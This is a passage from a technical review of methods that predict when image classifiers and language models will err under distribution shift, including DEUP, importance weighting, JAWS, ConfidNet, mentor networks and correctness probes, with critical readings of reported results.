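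Choosing the threshold carefully does not solve the problem by itself. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyses a rule that picks the smallest confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers, measured on labelled examples, under a limit. The rule's guarantee applies to a new example from the same source as the labelled ones.

### DEUP: learning from errors made in advance

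Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, try to make an error predictor extrapolate better by changing both its training errors and its inputs. The name stands for "direct epistemic uncertainty prediction". Epistemic uncertainty is the part of the expected loss that more data or a better model could remove. If the model predicts a number f(x), the true average is μ(x) and the noise has variance σ²(x), the expected squared loss is

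σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

The second term is the epistemic part. DEUP trains an error predictor to estimate the whole sum, then subtracts an estimate of the noise if one is available. A system that only has to decide whether to abstain can skip the subtraction, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether noise or ignorance caused it.

The method is mainly for a learner that repeatedly selects new points, has them labelled and retrains. Before each retraining, the current model predicts the new points, and the error predictor is trained to predict the losses. The losses are measured before retraining because a model makes few errors on data it has already learned from.

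But once the model has learned from the point, its error there shrinks, so the same input would have two conflicting targets. Lahlou and colleagues therefore describe each point in relation to the current training data, using some or all of these inputs:

- the logarithm of the estimated density, which measures how common such points are in the training data;
- the logarithm of the variance, which measures how much several plausible models disagree about the point;
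- a bit that records whether the point is in the training data;
- the point itself.

Density and variance can help the predictor with unfamiliar inputs. A new image may be unlike anything in the training data, but the predictor was trained on similarly low densities, because earlier points also had a low density before the model learned from them. The predictor only has to apply the relation it learned between density and error.

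A fixed dataset has no sequence of new points, so Lahlou and colleagues simulated one. They split CIFAR-10 into five folds and, for each, trained a classifier, a density model and a variance model on eight of the ten classes. They used images from the other two classes as unfamiliar examples for training the error predictor. They then retrained all three models on all ten classes and tested the system on SVHN's images of house numbers. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the loss of a ResNet-18 classifier on those images.

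| Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.287 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.381 |
| Variance model alone | 0.378 |
| Error predictor: image | 0.352 |
| Error predictor: image, density, variance | 0.382 |
| Error predictor: density, variance | 0.419 |
| Error predictor: density, variance, seen-before bit | 0.426 |

The predictor given only the input image did worse than the unprocessed variance, and adding the image to the density and variance made the result worse. However, including the input helped in one of the study's optimisation tasks.

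These correlations are weak evidence that a method can separate right answers from wrong ones. CIFAR-10 has no digit classes, so every answer on SVHN is wrong, and the correlation measures only whether the more confident mistakes get a higher predicted loss. DEUP and the ensemble had the same AUROC, 0.933, for telling SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images, and they took about the same amount of computation to train. A test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is more relevant because some answers are right. DEUP's scores correlated with the errors better than the other methods' scores did for every type of corruption.

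DEUP can still underestimate how large the errors are. In a test on drug combinations, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the size of the errors, compared with 0.30 for an ensemble. But its 68% intervals contained the true value only 36% of the time, compared with 11% for the ensemble's intervals.

The method assumes that density and variance have the same relationship to the loss on the new data as on the simulated shift. Hiding whole classes simulates the arrival of new classes, where the classifier gets every unfamiliar image wrong, so the predictor may also reject unfamiliar images that the classifier gets right, such as the brightened cat in the test by Guérin and colleagues. It may also miss the error on the cow on the beach if the density model assigns high density to sandy photographs and the variance model relies on the background too. It cannot detect a change of labels,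 because all its inputs describe x and the old training data.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the old labelled examples still have the right answers but occur in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by giving each example the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The average error rate on the new data then equals the average error rate on the old data with each input weighted by w(x), because p_old(x) · w(x) = p_new(x). In the two-group example, the model is never wrong in group A and is wrong 20% of the time in group B. If the groups shift from equal shares to 10% A and 90% B, the weights are .2 for A and 1.8 for B. The weighted error rate is .5 × .2 × 0 + .5 × 1.8 × .2 = 18%, which is the true new rate.

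The same weights can correct the selective risk at a given threshold. The corrected risk is the total weight of the accepted wrong answers divided by the total weight of all accepted answers. Developers can also use the weights in cross-validation to choose between models, a procedure that *Learning When to Stop* (2026) traces to 2007.

A developer can compute the weights without labels from the new data by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out.

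The method becomes unreliable when a few examples have very large weights. Suppose 1% of the old images had an unusual background and 40% of the new ones do. Among 1,000 labelled images, ten then have a weight of 40 and the other 990 a weight of .61. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size here is 61, so the 1,000 labelled images are about as informative as 61 labelled images from the new data. If the sample had contained five unusual images instead of ten, the estimated share of unusual backgrounds would be 25% instead of 40%. If it had contained none, weighting could not have recovered the errors on such images. The shift also goes undetected if the classifier that estimates the weights uses features that leave out the background, because every image then gets a weight of about 1.

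### JAWS: estimating errors with weights

Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022), in *JAWS*, use these weights to estimate the chance that a numerical prediction is off by more than a tolerance τ. Their example is the dose of a cancer treatment, which should be within about 10% of the best dose. The method has four steps:

1. For each labelled example, refit the model without it and record how far the refitted model's prediction is from the true value.
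2. For a new input x, take each refitted model's prediction and go up and down from it by the recorded error.
3. Give these upper and lower ends the normalised importance weights of their examples, and reserve the share w(x)/(Σw + w(x)) for the new input itself, at plus or minus infinity. The interval runs from the α quantile of the lower ends to the 1 − α quantile of the upper ends.
4. Find the smallest α for which the interval lies entirely within τ of the original prediction. The estimated chance that the prediction is acceptable is 1 − α.

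If the smallest α is .08, the estimate is 92%. The theorem for the intervals guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α, or 84% here, but only on average over inputs, not for each patient, and only for an α fixed in advance. The last step picks α after seeing the input, so the 84% is safer to treat as an estimate than as a guarantee, even though Prinster and colleagues present it as a worst-case bound.

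The reserved share makes the estimated chance of error somewhat cautious, because the estimate can never be below w(x)/(Σw + w(x)). With 200 labelled examples whose weights sum to 200, an input with a weight of 40 has an estimated chance of error of at least about 17%, however good the prediction looks.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on five tabular datasets, with 200 training examples each. They drew test points unevenly so that the effective sample size fell to about 50. The weighted intervals met the 90% coverage target on every dataset, for both neural networks and random forests, while the unweighted intervals fell below it on several. On a dataset about wave energy converters, the unweighted intervals kept their coverage however large the shift. They suspect that a shift reduces coverage only when it makes hard inputs more common, as one would expect from the argument from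 e(x).

Weighting did much less for ranking. The AUROC for finding errors was about the same with and without weighting at most tolerances, though it improved on one dataset, about wine quality. This is plausible because the labelled examples keep the same relative weights for every new input, so the weights mainly raise or lower all the estimates together. Importance weighting therefore helps more with the threshold problem than with errors that the predictor cannot recognise.

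The theorem assumes that the weights are known exactly and that every new input could also have occurred in the old data. Estimated weights performed almost as well in these tests, but the datasets had at most 99 features, and estimating weights for images or text is harder. Coverage varied more from run to run as the shift grew, by about as much as the smaller effective sample size would explain. Refitting a small network took one to one and a half hours per dataset, while an approximation that estimates the effect of leaving out each example took between 1 and 23 seconds. The approximation's guarantee holds only in the limit, for example as the number of training examples grows.

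### Certifying the accepted answers, or refusing

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, apply importance weighting directly to the accepted answers. The operator sets a minimum share of new inputs that the system must answer and a maximum share of those answers that may be wrong. The method either certifies a threshold that meets both requirements or refuses to certify one. Without the minimum, a system could meet the error limit by answering almost nothing.

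Certifying the error rate takes labelled examples from before the shift, and certifying the coverage takes unlabelled examples from after it. If the weights are known, the safety margin shrinks with the square root of both numbers, so halving it takes about four times as many examples of each kind. The examples that matter are those in the region where the system answers. In simulations, the number of labelled examples needed had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure of how uneven the weights are in that region, but only 0.03 with the overall effective sample size. In the blur example, this raises the number of labelled images needed, because the heavily weighted images are mostly clear ones, which the system accepts.

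Liu and colleagues prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify every achievable target, however much data is available. Their practical version therefore assumes that the shift changes only the proportions of a fixed set of groups, chosen in advance. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified 583 without violations when the weights were known. When the weights were estimated and the method allowed for their error, it certified only 8, also without violations. When it treated the estimated weights as exact, it had statistically significant violations in 662 settings.

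*Learning When to Stop* similarly concludes from earlier theory that a guarantee covering arbitrary shifts must either make assumptions about the shift or allow the system to abstain. Liu and colleagues' method abstained when they tested it on real data. They had labelled examples from SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia articles, and tried to certify a question-answering system on questions about news articles from NewsQA. A later analysis estimated that the required coverage was unattainable at every setting tested.

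## Tests on corrupted and shifted images

Images are well suited to testing error predictors under shift, because researchers can blur a photograph or switch to another hospital's slides and still know the correct class. An error predictor trained on ordinary mistakes is worth using after such a shift only if it still ranks answers better than maximum class probability (MCP), which needs no training.

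### Learned scores against MCP

Jaeger and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained convolutional classifiers on six image datasets, computed twelve confidence scores, and tested them on ordinary images and on three kinds of shift:

- **Corruption.** They applied 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths to the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each set of 10,000 images became 750,000.
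- **New populations.** Camelyon17 has tissue images from a different hospital, and iWildCam has wildlife photographs from cameras in other places. BREEDS, which draws on ImageNet, and a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes contain unseen subclasses, such as a new breed of a known animal.
- **New classes.** These images came from other datasets or from classes left out of training.

For the tests on new classes, the researchers removed the known-class images that the classifier got wrong. The result then depends only on whether the classifier's correct answers rank above its answers to new-class images, which it could not get right.

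Three of the twelve scores come from trained predictors. ConfidNet estimates TCP for a frozen classifier. Deep Gamblers adds an output that lets the classifier hold back part of its "bet", and uses that output as the score. A 2018 method by DeVries and Taylor trains a confidence output together with the class probabilities. The last two methods change the classifier, so Jaeger and colleagues compared all scores by AURC. The table gives AURC in thousandths, and lower is better.

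| Test | MCP | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| Camelyon17, other hospital | 143 | 132 | 218 | 282 |
| iWildCam, other cameras | 69.5 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 230 | 232 | 376 | 241 |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images | 226 | 224 | 243 | 226 |
| CIFAR-10, with house numbers | 429 | 427 | 422 | 420 |
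| CIFAR-100, with house numbers | 533 | 552 | 520 | 617 |
| CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet images | 321 | 285 | 291 | 338 |

ConfidNet did better than MCP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue from the other hospital, and much worse on iWildCam. The two were almost tied on corrupted CIFAR-100 images (290 against 289) and on BREEDS (176 against 175). Deep Gamblers and DeVries and Taylor's method did better than MCP on some new classes but worse on every new population in the table.

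Some of these differences come from the base model. Jaeger and colleagues chose for each score whether to train the classifier with dropout, and on CIFAR-100 they chose dropout for ConfidNet but not for MCP. The dropout network was less accurate on corrupted images (44.9% vs. 47.4%). The entropy score used the same network as ConfidNet and had an AURC of 308, so ConfidNet's 290 is a clear gain for a developer using that network. On TinyImageNet images, entropy reached 289 without any training, so most of ConfidNet's lead over MCP there probably comes from the network.

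ConfidNet already did poorly on iWildCam's ordinary test images, with an AURC of 143 compared with 62.3 for MCP, so the shift did not cause its failure. Jaeger and colleagues trained it for only eight passes through that dataset, compared with 220 on CIFAR-10, but four passes were enough for Camelyon17. A developer can catch this kind of failure before deployment by testing on ordinary held-out images.

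The largest softmax value of the classifier trained by Deep Gamblers was often a better confidence score than the output meant for abstaining. With dropout left on and 50 passes averaged, the softmax value had an AURC (lower is better) of 82.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, against 88.8 for the abstention output, and 216 against 376 on unseen subclasses of CIFAR-100. The abstention output did better on the hospital test, at 218 against 273. SelectiveNet's training procedure likewise helped more than its selection head on ordinary images.

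Replacing the classifier had a far larger effect than replacing the score. Switching from a convolutional network to a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet cut the AURC of MCP from 93.0 to 9.8 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 143 to 62.5 on tissue from the other hospital, but hardly changed it on iWildCam. The transformer classified 93.2% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 72.8% for the convolutional network. Jaeger and colleagues ran the learned predictors only on the convolutional classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show whether ConfidNet would add anything to the transformer.

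They also tested a threshold for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, chosen on validation images to keep selective risk below 15% using a method that allows for the limited sample size. The risk stayed within the limit on ordinary test images but exceeded it as the corruption grew stronger, first for the method's least cautious settings. The predicted probabilities also became less reliable. On CIFAR-10, expected calibration error rose from 0.02 on ordinary images to 0.11 on corrupted ones for ConfidNet, and from 0.03 to 0.16 for MCP.

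### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot measured how far selective accuracy falls below that of a perfect ordering after a shift. They tested on CIFAR-10, pooling the 15 corruptions at each strength, and on tissue images from Camelyon17. They also tested on artificial points in two interleaved crescents, which they sheared, rotated by 30 degrees or moved sideways. The gap grew with the severity of the shift, and they describe selective classifiers under shift as confidently wrong.

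The gap can widen even when the score separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. If a predictor always catches 80% of the errors and rejects 10% of the right answers, the gap grows from 1.2 to 9.7 points when the base model's error rate rises from 5% to 40%.

The AUROC removes this effect, but in tests by Jaeger and colleagues, MCP's AUROC still fell from 93.7% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 86.5% on corrupted ones, so the ranking also deteriorated. Rabanser and Papernot tested their trained loss predictor only on unshifted images, and their results don't show whether it would have narrowed the gap.

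### Mentor networks

ConfidNet is trained on errors the base model makes on ordinary images, then tested on shifted ones. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, instead trained an error predictor on errors made on shifted images. They call the predictor a mentor and the base model a mentee. The mentor is a separate network, either a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet. It receives only the image, not the base model's output, so it must predict both the base model's answer and whether that answer is right.

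The mentor has two heads for these two tasks. One outputs a probability for each class and learns to match the probabilities p of the base model. Its loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree:

L_d = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / m_k)

Here m_k is the mentor's probability for class k. The other head outputs a single probability that the base model is right, and its loss L_r is cross-entropy on the correctness label. Training minimises a blend of the two:

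L = α L_r + (1 − α) L_d, with α = (n/30)^q

Here n is the current pass through the data, out of 30, and q sets how quickly the weight moves from the imitation loss to the correctness loss. For CIFAR-10, q is 1, so the two losses have equal weight halfway through training. For a vision transformer mentor on ImageNet, q is 0.1, which gives the correctness loss 71% of the weight from the first pass.

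Training the mentors to imitate the base model helped. With ResNet-50 mentors and a vision transformer as the base model, removing the imitation loss L_d cut the average balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.9% to 59.3%. Training the head on only the predicted class, rather than all the class probabilities, gave 64.3%. Han and Zhang conclude that the full probabilities carry more information, but this 0.6-point difference is smaller than the spread between runs. On CIFAR-10, most of the benefit seems to come from learning which class the base model predicts.

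### Which errors teach a mentor most

Han and Zhang collected errors from nine sources: ordinary images, four corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and a change of colour saturation) and four adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image, computed from the base model's parameters, to cause a mistake. They started from images the base model had not trained on, and used 70% to train the mentor and 30% to test it. No photograph appeared in both parts, even in altered form. They trained each mentor on one source, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in every batch, and tested it on all nine.

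Mentors trained on adversarial errors did best on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for every combination of mentor and base model. Han and Zhang's explanation is that slightly altered images lie close to the boundary where the base model switches from one class to another, whereas most ordinary images lie far from it. Training on the altered images therefore helps the mentor learn where the boundary is.

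Part of the advantage of adversarial images could come from their containing more errors. The ResNet-50 base model was 96.98% accurate on CIFAR-10, which leaves only about 210 errors among the 7,000 ordinary training images, and attacking the same photographs produces more. Han and Zhang argue that quantity isn't the main factor, because a mentor trained on ordinary, noisy and adversarial images together had three times as many examples but reached 77.5%, only slightly above the 74.3% from one type of attack. But this compares numbers of images, and the number of errors matters more. Still, a shortage of errors can't explain the whole advantage, because on ImageNet the ordinary training images contained over 8,000 errors and mentors still learned more from the adversarial ones.

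The average also favours mentors trained on attacks, because four of the nine test sources are adversarial. A mentor trained on one attack is tested on images from that attack and from three closely related ones. Mentors trained on a corruption have the same advantage on the corruption tests.

Mentors predicted errors better when trained on weakly altered images. Han and Zhang trained mentors on CIFAR-10 images altered by one type of attack at four strengths. The average balanced accuracy was 74.3% with the weakest attack and 49.7%, no better than guessing, with the strongest. Han and Zhang attribute the decline to distance from the boundary. Another possible cause is that the original model gets few images right under a strong attack, which leaves the mentor with little variety among its examples of correct answers. Weaker speckle noise also gave better mentors, although the two lowest noise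 levels differed little.

Accuracy also depended on the choice of mentor network. For a ResNet-50 base model on CIFAR-10, vision transformer mentors trained on adversarial errors reached 73.1%, and ResNet-50 mentors 61.9%. Han and Zhang credit the transformer's ability to capture complex relationships in the data. To support this, they slightly changed the weights of trained mentors and found that the transformers' accuracy held up over a wider range of changes. This test measures a mentor's stability, so it supports their explanation only indirectly.

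### The ImageNet comparison

Han and Zhang combined these findings in SuperMentor, a vision transformer trained only on errors from one weak attack. They compared it with other scores on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 as the base model and three strengths of every corruption and attack. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50. The last column is their reported average, and the two before it are simple averages over the four sources of each kind.

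| Score | Ordinary images | Corruptions | Attacks | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperMentor | 73.3 | 69.0 | 71.6 | 70.4 |
| Steep slope loss | 68.6 | 68.4 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| MCP, threshold .7 | 77.5 | 73.2 | 56.1 | 65.1 |
| Trust score | 71.2 | 62.0 | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| ConfidNet | 67.8 | 61.5 | 56.4 | 59.3 |

SuperMentor has the highest average, but its whole lead comes from the attacks, and MCP did better on ordinary and corrupted images. The reported averages are consistent with counting each strength of each source once, in which case ordinary images make up one twenty-fifth of the average and the attacks almost half. Across the five sources other than attacks, weighted equally, MCP averages 74.0% and SuperMentor 69.8%. With a vision transformer as the base model, MCP's lead on corrupted images was larger, at 75.9% against 65.9% for SuperMentor.

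MCP failed on three of the four attacks, with balanced accuracy close to 50% at thresholds of .5 and .7 and between 46% and 52% at .9. A value below 50% means the system accepts a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. An attack can push the base model to a wrong class with high confidence, and MCP then rates the mistake as safe. A separate network that reads the image doesn't base its prediction on that confidence.

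The figures for the other methods are harder to interpret, because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. For the vision transformer, raising MCP's threshold from .7 to .9 cut its balanced accuracy on ordinary images from 78.3% to 58.3% without changing how it ranked the answers. ConfidNet scored ten points below MCP on ordinary images, which may also be due to a poor threshold. It could instead reflect a weakness on ImageNet, where Luo and colleagues had found that predictors trained on TCP ranked errors poorly. An AUROC for each method would have shown which explanation was right, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

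The methods in this comparison also differ in training data and design. ConfidNet, the trust score and the steep slope loss learned from ordinary images, while SuperMentor learned from attacked ones. Han and Zhang conclude that the source of the errors matters more than the loss function. Their comparison of identical mentors trained on different sources is better evidence for this than the table.

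Han and Zhang also tested SuperMentor on five more image collections that were not used to train it. Three of these put objects from nine broad ImageNet classes on new backgrounds. Balanced accuracy was 71.0% when the new background came from the same class, 70.9% when it came from a random class and 69.6% when it came from the next class in the list. A mentor that relied on the background would probably have done much worse in the last two cases. Balanced accuracy was lower on artistic renditions (62.2%) and sketches (62.6%). Han and Zhang give no results for MCP on these five collections, so it is unclear whether the mentor predicted errors better than the base model's own confidence did.

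On about 100,000 images of colorectal tissue, SuperMentor averaged 81.8%, ahead of ConfidNet at 76.5% and MCP at 72.1%. On this dataset it also led on ordinary images, with 88.5% against 85.1% for ConfidNet. But it reached only 56.9% when the colour saturation changed, and 64.1% with speckle noise, where MCP had 78.5%. The weakness with colour is a concern in practice because laboratories stain tissue differently, so slide colours vary between hospitals.

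### From one base model to another

Han and Zhang also tested each of their 324 mentors on the other base model. Mentors trained on the ResNet-50's errors predicted the vision transformer's errors, and vice versa. Most did about as well on the new model as on the original one.

The ResNet-50 also misclassified 80% of the ordinary ImageNet test images that the vision transformer got wrong. SuperMentor, trained on the ResNet-50's errors, flagged 76.5% of the 561 images that only the vision transformer got wrong, almost the same share as the 78.7% it flagged among images that both models got wrong. For the ResNet-50, which had classified the 561 images correctly, these flags were false alarms.

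The mentor therefore seems to detect images that are hard for any network more than the weaknesses of one particular network. This makes it easier to reuse when a developer replaces the base model, but less useful for predicting which of two models will fail on a given image.

Han and Zhang say that the mentor's vulnerabilities do not overlap with the base model's, citing maps of the image regions each network relies on in a few examples. They did not report attacks designed to fool both networks, so their attack results apply only to an attacker who targets the base model alone. An attacker who knows about the mentor could try to find a change that makes the base model err while the mentor predicts that the base model is correct.

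### Adapting ConfidNet to a new visual domain

Corbière and colleagues instead adapted the predictor with unlabelled images from the new domain. They wanted a network to label every pixel of real street photographs, but labels existed only for pictures from a computer game. A common approach is self-training, in which the network labels the real photographs, a score is used to select the pixels it probably got right, and a new network trains on those. If some of the selected labels are wrong, the new network learns the old one's mistakes.

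ConfidNet can supply the score, but it can learn TCP only on the game pictures, where the correct classes are known. Corbière and colleagues warn that its estimates may be much worse on real photographs, and they made two additions to prevent this.

The first is an adversarial loss, which despite its name has nothing to do with attacks on images. A second network, the discriminator D, looks at a map of ConfidNet's scores for all the pixels of a picture and estimates the chance that the picture came from the game. ConfidNet trains on the usual squared error for game pictures plus a penalty for each real photograph x:

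−λ log D(C(x))

Here C(x) is the map of scores and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the discriminator gives the map a .1 chance of coming from the game, the penalty is 2.3λ. If it gives a .5 chance, meaning it can't distinguish the two kinds of map, the penalty is .69λ. ConfidNet thus learns to make its maps for photographs resemble its maps for game pictures.

The second addition is an architecture that combines information at several scales, because street scenes contain both large and small objects. ConfidNet's parallel layers cover areas of different sizes around each pixel, and the network adds their outputs. Corbière and colleagues left out the copied encoder because it would have needed too much memory.

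The test used 24,966 labelled game pictures and 2,975 unlabelled photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. After the new network had trained on the selected labels, it was scored by intersection over union on separate photographs, averaged over 19 classes.

| Score used to select labels | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 47.6% |
| ConfidNet with several scales | 48.5% |
| ConfidNet with adversarial loss | 49.0% |
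| ConfidNet with both | 49.9% |

The starting network, which had no self-training, scored 45.5%, so even plain ConfidNet selected useful labels. The adversarial loss added 1.4 points and the multiple scales 0.9 points. These figures measure the predictor only indirectly, through the network trained on the labels it selected. In a direct check, the full version selected a higher share of correct labels than MCP at every level of coverage. The gains were uneven, though, and the IoU on trains, a rare class, fell from 1.7% to zero.

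The adversarial loss assumes that confidence maps should look alike in both domains, which is questionable. A segmentation network usually makes more mistakes in a new domain, so its true TCP maps should have more low values there. The loss penalises ConfidNet for predicting this difference. Self-training can still work, because it only requires the scores to rank pixels by how safe they are, but a system that used the scores as probabilities of being right could become overconfident.

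### Which shifts an ordinary predictor survives

The table gives AUROC figures, in percent, from Jaeger and colleagues for ConfidNet and MCP before and after each shift. They show how well a predictor trained on ordinary errors still detects errors after the shift. In each row, the two scores ranked the errors of classifiers with the same accuracy.

| Shift | MCP before | MCP after | ConfidNet before | ConfidNet after |
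|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruption | 93.7 | 86.5 | 94.2 | 87.8 |
| Camelyon17, other hospital | 89.2 | 71.2 | 95.6 | 73.6 |
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 93.8 | 78.0 | 93.8 | 77.9 |

ConfidNet holds up best on corrupted images. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 drops by about six points, but it keeps its small lead over MCP, and on CIFAR-100 it also ranked errors better than the entropy of the same network. It holds up less well on images from a new hospital, where its lead shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.4 and its AUROC of 73.6% is too low to catch most errors without rejecting many right answers. On unseen subclasses it does no better or worse than MCP, and both become much less reliable.

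Results on new classes are similar. ConfidNet usually came within a few percent of MCP's AURC. Likewise, in Chen and colleagues' test on unseen classes, probes on a network trained with clean labels matched MCP but did not beat it. Under adversarial attacks, at the threshold Han and Zhang used, ConfidNet was little better than guessing. SuperMentor did better because it was trained on attacked images. None of these tests changed the correct labels of familiar inputs.

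## Tests on language models

A language model may answer trivia questions, solve arithmetic problems and write code, while its developer has correctness labels for only one or two of these tasks. An error predictor is therefore often used on tasks it was not trained on. To be useful, it must predict errors better than output confidence, the probability that the language model gives to the tokens of its own answer. Output confidence is the counterpart of MCP.

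### From one task to another

Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on ten datasets with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the task it was trained on, a probe at the last token of the exact answer predicted errors clearly better than output confidence did. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 on TriviaQA, against 0.75 for the best confidence score, and 0.92 on mathematics problems, against 0.71.

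Most probes still scored above 0.5 on the other datasets, but they rarely beat the best confidence score, so the results are only weak evidence for a general signal of correctness. The exceptions were pairs of datasets that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The test also favoured the probes, because Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token on the dataset used for testing and counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7. A reversed signal still separates right answers from wrong ones, but an operator without labels for the new task would not know that it is reversed.

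Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, reached a more hopeful result with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. They then averaged the activations over the questions that the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for the others, and took the difference between the two averages:

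w = μ_right − μ_wrong

A new question's score is the position of its activations along the direction w. The researchers learned w on TriviaQA and tested it on five other datasets. Three ask for facts: the country of a city, the birth year of a notable person, and the winner of an Olympic gold medal. The other two are simple sums and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. For comparison, the researchers also trained a classifier on a separate model's embeddings of the questions, and asked each of the six language models to state its confidence. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

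| Test dataset | Direction from TriviaQA | Classifier on the question's text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

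On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, but its performance dropped much more than the direction's on the other factual datasets. The activations therefore contain information about the model's own abilities that the wording of the question does not. On GSM8K, the direction performed close to chance. A direction learned on GSM8K did predict success there, so the activations contain the information along a different direction.

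These results show that a probe can transfer between sets of factual questions, but not that it beats output confidence, because the comparison left out the probability the model assigned to its answer. Stated confidence is a weak substitute, and for some models it was no better than guessing on most datasets.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report the most negative results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They used seven datasets and three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and trained logistic regression probes on activations at the end of the answer. The probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions but mostly failed to transfer to or from biology questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

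To explain this, they compared the directions of the probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, but the probes for the two factual sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7. More similar probes also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. "Orthogonal" is too strong a word for this, though, because two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model's activations typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. A similarity of 0.3 would be far from both perfect agreement and chance.

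A probe trained on six of the seven datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. The best weighted sum of six separate probes, one for each of the other datasets, also did worse, even though its weights were fitted to the seventh dataset's labels. But a single probe trained on all seven datasets was only slightly worse than the seven specialised ones. A developer who has labels for every expected task can therefore use one probe for all of them.

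The two 2025 studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found transfer among factual questions but little or none from factual questions to GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that the directions they learned on their smaller datasets were mostly close to orthogonal. Three of their five transfer tests use factual questions, which explains much of the difference in tone between the studies. The transfer from trivia to sums such as 5 plus 2 is surprising. It suggests that transfer may depend on whether the model recalls an answer or works it out in several steps, rather than simply on whether the question is about facts or numbers.

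### Judging code in a new language or benchmark

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared trained predictors with output confidence on two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs per problem. It then received the problem with one of its own programs and had to answer Yes or No to whether the program was correct. The researchers ran the benchmark's tests to determine the right answer.

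A predictor can forecast program correctness, which is whether the program passes its tests, or verdict correctness, which is whether the model's Yes or No about its program was right. If the model rejects a faulty program, the program is wrong but the verdict is right. Both models judged their own code poorly, with a balanced accuracy between 57% and 74%, so it would be useful to know which verdicts to trust.

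They tested six predictors:

- output confidence, which is the probability of Yes when predicting program correctness and the probability of the chosen answer when predicting verdict correctness;
- a linear probe on the hidden state from which the model produces its verdict;
- LAT (linear artificial tomography), which finds the main direction separating passing from failing programs for the same problem, and which they used only for program correctness;
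- EigenScore, which measures how far apart the hidden states of several programs for one problem lie, and needs no labels;
- counterfactual simulation and the value probe, two methods that first locate the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict.

For the change of benchmark, they trained on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and tested on BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that call software libraries, then did the reverse. For the change of language, they trained on one language and tested on another, using 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. No problem appeared in both training and testing, and they chose the layers without looking at the shifted data. The table gives the AUROC for verdict correctness.

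| Model and predictor | Same language | Other language | LiveCodeBench, trained there | LiveCodeBench, trained on the other | BigCodeBench, trained there | BigCodeBench, trained on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.555 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.639 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-Coder, simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.680 | 0.560 | 0.453 |
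| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.740 | 0.695 | 0.579 | 0.485 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.569 | 0.544 | 0.597 | 0.598 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.829 | 0.476 | 0.507 | 0.478 |
| gpt-oss, simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.779 | 0.556 | 0.601 | 0.572 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.695 | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

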